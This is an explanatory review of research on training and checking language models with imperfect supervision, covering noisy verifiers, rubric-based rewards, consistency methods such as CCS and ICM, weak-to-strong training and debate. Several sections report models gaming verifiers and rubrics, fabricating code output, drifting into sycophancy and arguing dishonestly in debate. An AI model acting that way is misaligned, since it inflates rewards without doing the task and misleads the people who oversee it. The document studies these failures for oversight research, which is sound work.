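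Models can tolerate a lot of random noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems and reversed the test results of every reply to a random share of the prompts. With correct results, the model's average score on held-out problems was 89.0%. Reversing the results for up to 20% of prompts lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30%, which leaves a signal of 0.4, lowered it by 2 points. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. There were only 90 held-out problems, and the confidence intervals include losses of several points even at low noise.

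Reversing results for individual replies did more harm than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863 for individual replies, based on only two runs, and 0.883 for whole groups. The error rate was the same in both cases, so it doesn't alone determine how well the model learns.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The error model assumes that a verifier's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Random flips meet this assumption by design, but a real verifier tends to repeat its mistakes on similar text, as the vision-language model did on similar tissue images. Here, the language model being trained can also produce more of the text that the verifier misjudges.

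Suppose a verifier accepts every reply that contains a certain phrase, and 2% of wrong replies contain it. If the verifier makes no other mistakes, ρ+ is 0.02 and the signal is high, at 0.98. But a wrong reply with the phrase gets the same reward as a correct one, so training can make the phrase more common. If every reply ends up containing it, ρ+ is 1 and the signal is 0.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training models to add and subtract decimal numbers. When the verifier wrongly rejected a particular format, the models learned to avoid it and still reached about the same final accuracy. False positives, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer, did more harm. One verifier accepted answers close to the correct one, and within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, so learning stalled.

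In other runs, the verifier accepted any reply that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect verifier. The model mostly went on reasoning correctly after adding "Certainly", but with "python" it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. For example, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637 for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

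The verifier's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau, despite the higher error rate. This is presumably because training toward the middle of a symmetric range is still training toward the correct answer.

Similar failures occur without deliberately planted errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's replies came to consist only of the words "Thought Process:", because the language model judging them tended to approve such openings. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the real tests with language models that predicted the test results. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge led to a peak score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests, but training with a 4-billion-parameter judge led to a peak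 of only 0.704. With the smaller judge, the true score later fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards rose.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied tests that were naturally too lenient and found that training did not increase the share of false positives. The model's accuracy on held-out problems stayed within the margin the researchers had set in advance. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an audit could have identified before training.

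One remedy for verifier errors is to use a more reliable verifier on some of the training steps. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, when training would otherwise have plateaued, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to reduce the problem to a delay. Preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step. If the perfect verifier is a human expert, preventing a collapse this way saves only half of the expert's work.

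### Rubrics in medicine and science

Reward hacking means raising a reward without doing the intended task better. With rubrics, it can happen because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) to score replies during training, and another used a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the replies with the same rubrics, but its grades played no part in training.

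At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds. For example, both judges gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion or only implied something the criterion required it to state.

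The second comparison tested the rubrics by having the panel compare replies from the untrained model and the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

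The likely reason is that the rubrics gave little weight to accuracy or things to avoid. Criteria about these made up only 8.6% of the weight, while criteria that reward a reply for containing something made up 90.2%. A longer reply has more chances to earn those rewards, and its extra mistakes usually don't lower its score. During training, replies became longer and contained more false claims. A better judge can apply the written criteria more accurately, but it can't deduct points for a fault that no criterion mentions.

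Overall quality fell less with the stronger judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each setting only once and that their evidence about the rubrics' contents is correlational. They did not test whether adding more criteria about mistakes would solve the problem.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and tested it on separate medical questions. The score from the judge used in training climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't earn a reward every time with the same shortcut. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's score by up to 3 points in medicine and 7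 points in science.

Stopping training earlier would have helped more than dropout. In science, the model trained on full rubrics peaked at 67.5%, while the best model trained with dropout averaged 57.4% late in training. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a judge. The model writes replies after being shown the rubric, and a program measures how much less likely the same replies would be without it. This gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

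### Rubrics that reward false certainty

A rubric can also contain a criterion that is wrong. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such criteria in *ImpossibleRubrics*. They used questions that ask for a firm conclusion when the supplied evidence does not support one, so an honest reply has to point out that lack of support.

For each question, a language model wrote a rubric, and Claude Opus 5 wrote a reply designed to score as highly as possible on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored this reply and an honest one using the rubric. Claude Opus 5 also checked its own reply against a certificate, a list, prepared in advance, of what an honest reply must and must not claim. The rubric failed if Claude Opus 5's reply violated the certificate but scored at least as well as the honest one.

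One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no such probability and no trials on preventing infection. The generated rubric still awarded 15 points for giving a percentage with one decimal place, 15 for expressing no uncertainty, and 20 for answering "0.0%" on preventing infection, on the grounds that no trials existed. A reply that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest reply scored 36.

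Across 150 questions, the rubrics failed in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 especially difficult questions, the failure rates were 36% to 98%. Telling three of the models to write rubrics that rewarded faithful use of the evidence lowered their failure rates on these questions, but only to between 22% and 49%.

Rubrics based on the certificates never failed on the same 45 questions. But each certificate already describes an honest answer to its question, and one of the researchers inspected and revised all the certificates by hand. That is close to having an expert label for every question, which rubrics are supposed to make unnecessary.

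The failure rates also depend heavily on the model that does the final check. Qin and colleagues had three models check the same set of 45 rubrics, replies and scores. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The main results used Claude Opus 5, so the failure rates reported there may be too low, although the researchers could not determine which checker was most accurate.

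The experiment involved no training. The model that wrote the designed replies was given the rubric, whereas a model in training usually receives only the reward and has to find by trial and error that false certainty raises it. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing defects in rubrics before training begins, leaving fewer for the model to find.

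## Logical consistency as supervision for language models

A statement and its negation cannot both be true. This rule applies to every subject, so using it to check a model's answers doesn't require an expert, whereas writing a rubric or reference answer does. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of the language model Llama 2 70B, which answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" One of those answers must be wrong, and a program can detect this without any information about birds. BeliefBank, a system from 2021, stored a model's answers to many questions and used a logic solver to flip those that conflicted with the rest.

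The rule removes only one of the two bits of uncertainty about a statement and its negation, because it excludes two of the four possible pairs of answers. The remaining bit is which statement is true, which was the original question. A method that trains on consistency has to get that bit elsewhere, usually from what the model learned in pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text.

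### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for that knowledge in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a small classifier, or probe, on the activations and leaves the language model itself unchanged:

1. A program answers each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
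2. The language model processes both versions, and the program records the activations at the end of each.
3. The program subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply learn which word came last.
4. The probe gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, and training adjusts it to lower the loss.

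The loss for one question is

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second measures confidence, since one of the probabilities should be close to 0.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
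| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss needs both terms because a probe could minimize the consistency term alone by always answering 0.5, and the confidence term alone by always answering 0.

The first two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so the loss can't distinguish a probe from one that reverses every answer. This leaves one choice for the whole probe, whether to reverse its answers, and a few expert labels could settle it. If a probe is right 71% of the time in the correct direction, a majority vote over nine labeled questions picks that direction about 91% of the time. Burns and colleagues instead reported whichever direction scored higher on the test questions. They note that conjunctions could in principle identify the correct direction without labels. For example, a reversed probe would call "cats are mammals and 2 + 2 = 5"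 true but "cats are mammals" false, which is a contradiction.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on ten datasets of questions with two possible answers. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction to make each answer equally common, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When wrongly answered questions preceded the real one, direct accuracy for one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop rather than the wrong answers.

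A more serious problem than the reversed direction is that many properties besides truth are consistent under negation. A statement cannot be both left-wing and not left-wing, or both polite and not polite. Step 3 removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS then implicitly assumes the most prominent remaining difference is truth.

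### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) relies more on the model's own understanding of the task. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. The model then trains on those labels.

The score of a set of labels is

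U = α × P − I

To calculate P, a program shows the model all the labeled examples except one, records the log probability the model gives to the missing label, repeats this for each example, and adds up the results. The term I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both labeled correct, or reply A labeled better than B and B labeled better than A. The weight α starts at 50.

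Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with the claim that lying is more harmless than honesty, the claim that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Exactly one claim in each opposing pair is true, so logic allows four labelings. Two of these treat both pairs alike, one favoring honesty and correct code and the other favoring lying and cheating. A pretrained model has learned what "harmless" means, so it gives the first of these two a higher score. CCS has no such way to choose between a labeling and its reverse.

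The search has four steps:

1. It gives random labels to about eight examples and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, the search tries every consistent combination for the two examples and picks the one with the highest score.
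4. It keeps the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks.

A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step but only a 2% chance after 1,000 steps, so the search can escape a poor set of labels early on. Because step 3 comes before step 4, a correct new label can also overturn an old mistake instead of being rejected for contradicting it.

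Wen and colleagues found that optimizing the score alone left many contradictions, which the weights help explain. With α at 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, since the formula counts it in both orders. A drop in a single label's probability from 0.90 to 0.865 lowers it by about as much.

The table gives percent accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models on each set of labels. CCS trains only a probe, and its scores are for the best layer and the better direction.

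| Task | Correct or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Detecting misconceptions | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better reply | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | – |

ICM came within about a point of training on the correct labels. It beat human labels at choosing replies, but only one person had labeled each example, while the test answers were a majority vote of four people. For the last task, Wen and colleagues also had five people judge which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test pairs, so human labels, too, can be consistent without being accurate.

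The logical rules contributed less than the model's own predictions. Removing the rules made results only moderately worse on misconceptions, but when the task was choosing replies, the search nearly always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's success and that the rules mainly prevent this failure.

They also found that ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate labels whose errors were random. With the medical images discussed earlier, by contrast, random errors did less harm than a model's systematic ones. One difference is that the image classifier learned another model's mistakes, whereas ICM's labels came from the same model that then used them. Wen and colleagues suspect that a model's own labels fit its existing understanding better.

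### How many human judgements coherence replaces

Wen and colleagues tested a faster version of ICM on Anthropic's own models. They used 5,000 pairs of replies to train a reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning, and then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about the same as an assistant whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The ICM-based assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so the test didn't directly measure what users would prefer.

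Reward models trained using ICM on 5,000 unlabeled pairs beat those trained on 512 human judgements by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15.2% for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. With 5,000 human judgements, the human-supervised reward model was better for Sonnet and slightly worse for Haiku, so matching ICM on Sonnet took somewhere between 512 and 5,000 judgements. The human judgements helped most on two difficult test sets, where they brought Sonnet's accuracy to 66% while most of the other reward models were close to chance.

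ICM cannot recover a preference that nothing in the model's training or prompt suggests. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems where the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM's labels were no more accurate than chance. A lawyer's reading of "significant imbalance" is less arbitrary, but a model that applied the term differently could produce coherent labels for the wrong concept. Wen and colleagues accept that people still have to check whether a model interprets written principles as intended.

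### Fine-tuning on facts and implications

Rules richer than negation can give more information about the right answer, provided that some facts are known. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) fine-tuned a language model on implications such as "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal". They used semantic loss, which penalizes a model for assigning probability to answers that break a rule.

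Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 to whether a daffodil is a flower and 0.3 to whether it is mortal. The rule that flowers are mortal forbids only "flower and not mortal", so it holds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, and the loss is 0.82. Training can lower this loss by moving the model's answer to whether a daffodil is a flower towards "no". Calanzone and colleagues prevent this by adding the known fact that a daffodil is a flower to the rule. Only "flower and mortal" is then allowed, with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which gives a loss of 1.43. Moving either answer towards "yes" lowers this loss, which approaches zero only when both probabilities are close to 1.

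A model with 770 million parameters was trained on facts about 7 entities and tested on 12,636 facts about 85 entities, with 2,224 general implications. Consistency is the share of implications that hold, counting only those whose condition the model labels true. Before training, the model's F1 was 0.81 and its consistency was 0.83.

| Facts used in training | Ordinary fine-tuning, F1 | Ordinary fine-tuning, consistency | Semantic loss, F1 | Semantic loss, consistency |
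|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the conditions of rules | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5% of all training facts | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 75% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because ordinary fine-tuning had no information about the rules' conclusions. About 90% of the facts were false, and the model learned to call nearly everything false. Yet it still scored 0.72 on consistency, so consistency is a poor measure of accuracy. A fairer comparison, which the table does not include, would use a logic program to deduce the conclusions and then train on them as ordinary labels. With 5% of the facts, semantic loss made the model more consistent but left its F1 the same as before training. With 10% or more, ordinary fine-tuning had the higher F1.

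### Why coherence can work, and what it still needs

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a theory of why a model can improve by making its answers more coherent with one another. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as their joint log probability under the model.

In one example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses on burgers and fries. It gives mayonnaise on both a probability of 0.30. The other four combinations pair mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries, and each has a probability of 0.175. When each food is considered separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 to 0.30), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, because it takes 1.74 bits to describe, compared with 2.51 for mustard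 and ketchup.

Coherence therefore works as a regularizer, a penalty that discourages complicated explanations of the training labels. Qiu and colleagues choose the set of answers that best balances accuracy on N labeled questions against description length. If the correct answers take B bits to describe under the model, then with 95% probability the accuracy of the chosen answers is at least

1 − √((4B + 11.5)/N)

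With 1,000 labels, this guarantees 36% accuracy if B is 100 and 67% if a better pretrained model reduces B to 25, but it guarantees nothing without labels. Methods like ICM work without labels for the task, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to supervision already in the pretrained model. They conjecture that optimizing coherence alone can then be equivalent to their full objective, but support this only with a heuristic argument. The guarantee covers the worst case, and they did not compare coherence with other regularizers.

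In one experiment, a billion-parameter model repeatedly answered 100 math problems, using its answers to other problems as examples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. On problems outside this set, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

### When another feature is more prominent than truth

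Most of these successes came from convenient datasets, with balanced classes, questions that have definite answers, and no property more obvious to the model than the one researchers were looking for. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these conveniences one at a time.

They tested CCS and a related probe that uses the direction in which the activations vary most. They also tested bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels examples and then uses those labels to label them again. They used it in place of ICM, which they did not test, because it has similar accuracy and takes much less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which a probe learns from labels on an easy task, here comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that it will work on a harder one. The language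 models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

The first test added irrelevant features to a task where the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. In one version, the prompt said that a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding unusual punctuation to a random solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing the solution's tense changed most by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the most prominent feature to the model.

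They then used political statements that had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the labels for political leaning better than those for correctness. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, this was still true of every method except ensembles of probes. When the prompt asked for sexually explicit comments from news sites, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

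### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Unbalanced training data can make CCS perform worse because of the subtraction in step 3. If every solution in the training set is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". As expected, CCS did significantly worse when all the math solutions in the training set were correct. Surprisingly, it did at least as well as on balanced data when they were all incorrect.

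A more realistic task was to detect malicious sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used those sequences reached an AUC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which didn't use them, reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model. CCS had reached 0.75 with the 8B model when the data was balanced. Lawyers would face the same difficulty with online contracts, because more than nine sentences in ten are fair.

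The third test mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and intermediate scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total variance in scores came from differences among the math solutions. This share is 50% if a method scores both kinds of claim the same way. It would be 80% if the averages were equal and the opinions' scores had half the standard deviation of the solutions' scores. Every method that worked without labels for the task stayed below 60%, even though some distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC above 0.8.

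Overconfidence is unsurprising for CCS because its loss penalizes assigning a probability of 0.5 to both a claim and its negation, even when the answer is uncertain. But the mixture was also artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and some methods were sensitive to which dataset a claim came from.

### Easier labels and ensembles

Canavan and colleagues had hoped that two additions would help. The first trained a probe on both the CCS loss and labels from the easy task, so that the labels would rule out irrelevant features. The second combined 128 or 256 probes, weighting them by how well they agreed with each other or did on the easy task.

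Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable on any of the three problems. Ensembles made the methods more robust to some irrelevant features, and ensembles of the variance-based probes were the exceptions on factual correctness. But one such ensemble, weighted by the easy task, separated correct from incorrect solutions poorly on the mixture of math and politics. The remedy from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* made no appreciable difference when the prompt included a professor's opinion.

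These results show that success on a standard benchmark is weak evidence that a method will work on tasks where nobody can supply labels. On such a task, a probe that had learned political leaning instead of truth would give confident, consistent answers, and nobody would have the labels to detect the mistake. Canavan and colleagues tested no methods that fine-tune the language model, so their results don't rule out better methods.

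### Consistency alongside ground truth

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train language models for self-consistency much more widely. Their main reason is that some faults can't be detected from a single answer. For example, a model is sycophantic if it changes its answer to suit the user's stated opinion, and detecting this requires comparing its answers to two versions of the same question.

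They propose a function φ that is 0 when a group of answers is consistent and −1 when it is not. One version of their training objective is to maximize

L + λ × (average of φ)

where L is an ordinary training objective and λ sets the weight of consistency. If 20% of the groups are inconsistent and λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.1. They also describe a strict constraint and a form of posterior regularization, which moves the model towards the nearest consistent set of probabilities.

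Pres and colleagues keep L and want it to include correct answers or externally defined rewards, because consistency alone has trivial solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. As an alternative, they suggest consistency training after ordinary training, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This preserves the model's knowledge, but also its mistakes. They note that one of their examples, training a model to state how likely its answers are to be right, requires correct answers from outside the model.

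Sycophancy also shows why consistency needs such an anchor. Suppose a model answers a question correctly when the user gives no opinion and wrongly when the user suggests a wrong answer. Training can make the two answers agree by correcting the second or by making the first wrong too, and φ is 0 either way. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models built for the experiment.

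Canavan and colleagues' results suggest that the anchor should come from the task itself, since labels for comparing numbers did not keep probes from tracking political leaning. A small anchor may be enough if it is only used to check what a method has learned. On 50 expert-labeled sentences, half of them unfair, a probe with 90% accuracy would get 45 right on average, while one that mostly tracks some other feature and has 60% accuracy would get 30. Correcting the second probe would probably take more labels than detecting that it is wrong.

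## Training and checking models with a few expert judgements

Fifty expert labels may show that a model has learned the wrong concept, but training needs verdicts on far more outputs than an expert can read. The 2016 paper on scalable oversight called this a limited oversight budget. Developers who face it can train a model to predict the expert's verdicts or to learn from a weaker supervisor. They can also have the expert read only a small part of each output, such as a step that a rival model flags as wrong or a few random steps.

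### Reward models

In the most common method, people read pairs of replies and say which is better. A reward model, which is a network that gives each reply a score r, learns to predict these verdicts from the difference between the two scores:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the actual verdicts as probable as possible. The network can then score millions of replies that nobody has read, and reinforcement learning uses those scores as rewards.

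A small sample of judgements can miss rare faults. If one reply in 1,000 invents a court ruling, a sample of 500 replies has a 61% chance of containing no such case. The sample may also fail to separate what the expert wants from something that usually comes with it. If the better of two legal explanations is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, a reward model that measures only length agrees with the expert 80% of the time. Reinforcement learning would then make replies longer, much as it did with the medical rubrics.

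Collecting more judgements reduces these problems but doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. The annotators who favored replies with a US hotline number would probably have favored them in 50,000 comparisons too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, acknowledge that a substitute for human judgement learned from a limited sample is likely to be flawed. The judgements also become outdated as training changes the model. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, people usually judge replies before training starts, so more and more of their judgements are about replies that the model no longer writes.

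It is hard to say in general how many judgements are enough, but it took between 512 and 5,000 to match Wen and colleagues' coherence method on Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels a large set of examples, and a stronger model, the student, trains on those labels. The supervisor can be a small model that has learned from a few expert labels. The student may end up more accurate than the supervisor because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires. The usual measure of success is

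share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

OpenAI researchers introduced this measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, with an extra loss term that favored confident answers. On language tasks, the fine-tuned GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, which was well above the model that supplied the labels but below GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

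The supervisor's accuracy does not determine how good the student will be. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that learn by methods such as linear regression on fixed features. Such a student copies the errors it is able to represent and filters out the others. In the simplest case, its squared error is

ceiling error + the part of the supervisor's error that the student copies

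The student therefore beats its supervisor only if the part of the supervisor's error it filters out is larger than the ceiling error. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Li and Cai also cite 2025 experiments in which the gains depended on how well supervisor and student complemented each other, as well as on accuracy.

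Another of their examples shows why unlabeled data can't settle the question. Each case has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. A supervisor gives the score 2u + z + v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The true score is either ½u + v or its negative, −½u − v. The table gives the squared errors and the share recovered, which is calculated from errors instead of accuracies.

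| True score | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 | −44% |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 1 | 29% |

The features, the supervisor's labels and the student are identical in both rows, so unlabeled data alone cannot show whether training the student is worthwhile. If these were the only two possibilities, one expert label would be enough to tell them apart. A higher share recovered also doesn't guarantee a more accurate student. In this table, the student with the higher share is less accurate than the other, because its supervisor was so much worse.

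With several supervisors, a developer also has to decide how much weight to give each one. Li and Cai show that for k supervisors, this requires estimating at most k − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. A modest number of expert labels can therefore be enough to choose the weights. Their theory also applies when the supervisors are labeling functions, so the most accurate rule in a set is not always the most useful for training the end model. But the theory covers only squared error and students whose predictions are a linear function of the training labels, a condition that fine-tuning a whole language model does not meet.

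### Bringing in experts only at the end

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes sandwiching, a way to test oversight methods. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts judge only the final result.

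A first experiment by Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants could chat with an unreliable assistant while they answered either difficult exam questions or, within five minutes, questions about a story of about 5,000 words. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small, with 100 questions and five people per task. The researchers excluded one person per task who had outperformed the assistant without help, because the design requires participants who know less than the assistant.

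### Debate and the disputed step

A person chatting with a model has to notice its mistakes without help. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right, so each model has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the amount of human judgement needed does not grow with the length of the task. Suppose a lawyer has written a procedure for reviewing a contract, and some of its steps require human judgement. In the simplest protocol:

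1. Model A carries out the procedure and writes down every step.
2. Model B names one step that it believes is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If A has made a mistake, an honest B can point to it; otherwise, any step B names will pass the check. The lawyer reads one disputed clause whether the contract has 1,000 clauses or 100,000. This version lets the judge question separate copies of each model, which cannot coordinate their answers. In another version, without the copies, A states the intermediate result halfway through the work, B chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this with the chosen half, narrowing 1,000 steps to one in ten rounds.

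Human judgements vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyzed a version in which the same question can get different answers. Their example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. A leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If B objects, human raters look at the study, and A wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

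The number of ratings needed in this version depends on how sensitive the final result is to human opinion. If a shift of 1 percentage point in the answers can change the probability of the final result by at most K points, the number of ratings grows with K², regardless of the length of the task. Even for K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the judge has to estimate the share of raters who give a particular answer to within a sixth of a percentage point. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding how the number of ratings grows than for estimating how many would be needed in practice.

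The models must also be able to write out their reasoning in steps that a person with enough time could check in full. Otherwise, a dishonest model could quickly produce an argument whose flaw an honest opponent would need an impractically long time to find. The honest model also has to predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold if the judges were consistently wrong about some questions.

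### Spot checks on a single model

Debate also requires one of the two models to argue for the truth and to be about as capable as its opponent. If both models have the same blind spot, B never names the faulty step. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single untrusted model is enough if the result is ε-robust, meaning that it would stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers were changed.

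For example, suppose a company rejects any contract in which a lawyer would call more than 100 clauses unfair. A contract has 1,000 clauses, of which 151 are unfair, but a model classifies it as acceptable. To support that classification, the model must give false answers about at least 51 clauses, since 50 false answers would still leave 101 labelled unfair. The correct result is therefore robust for ε = 0.05.

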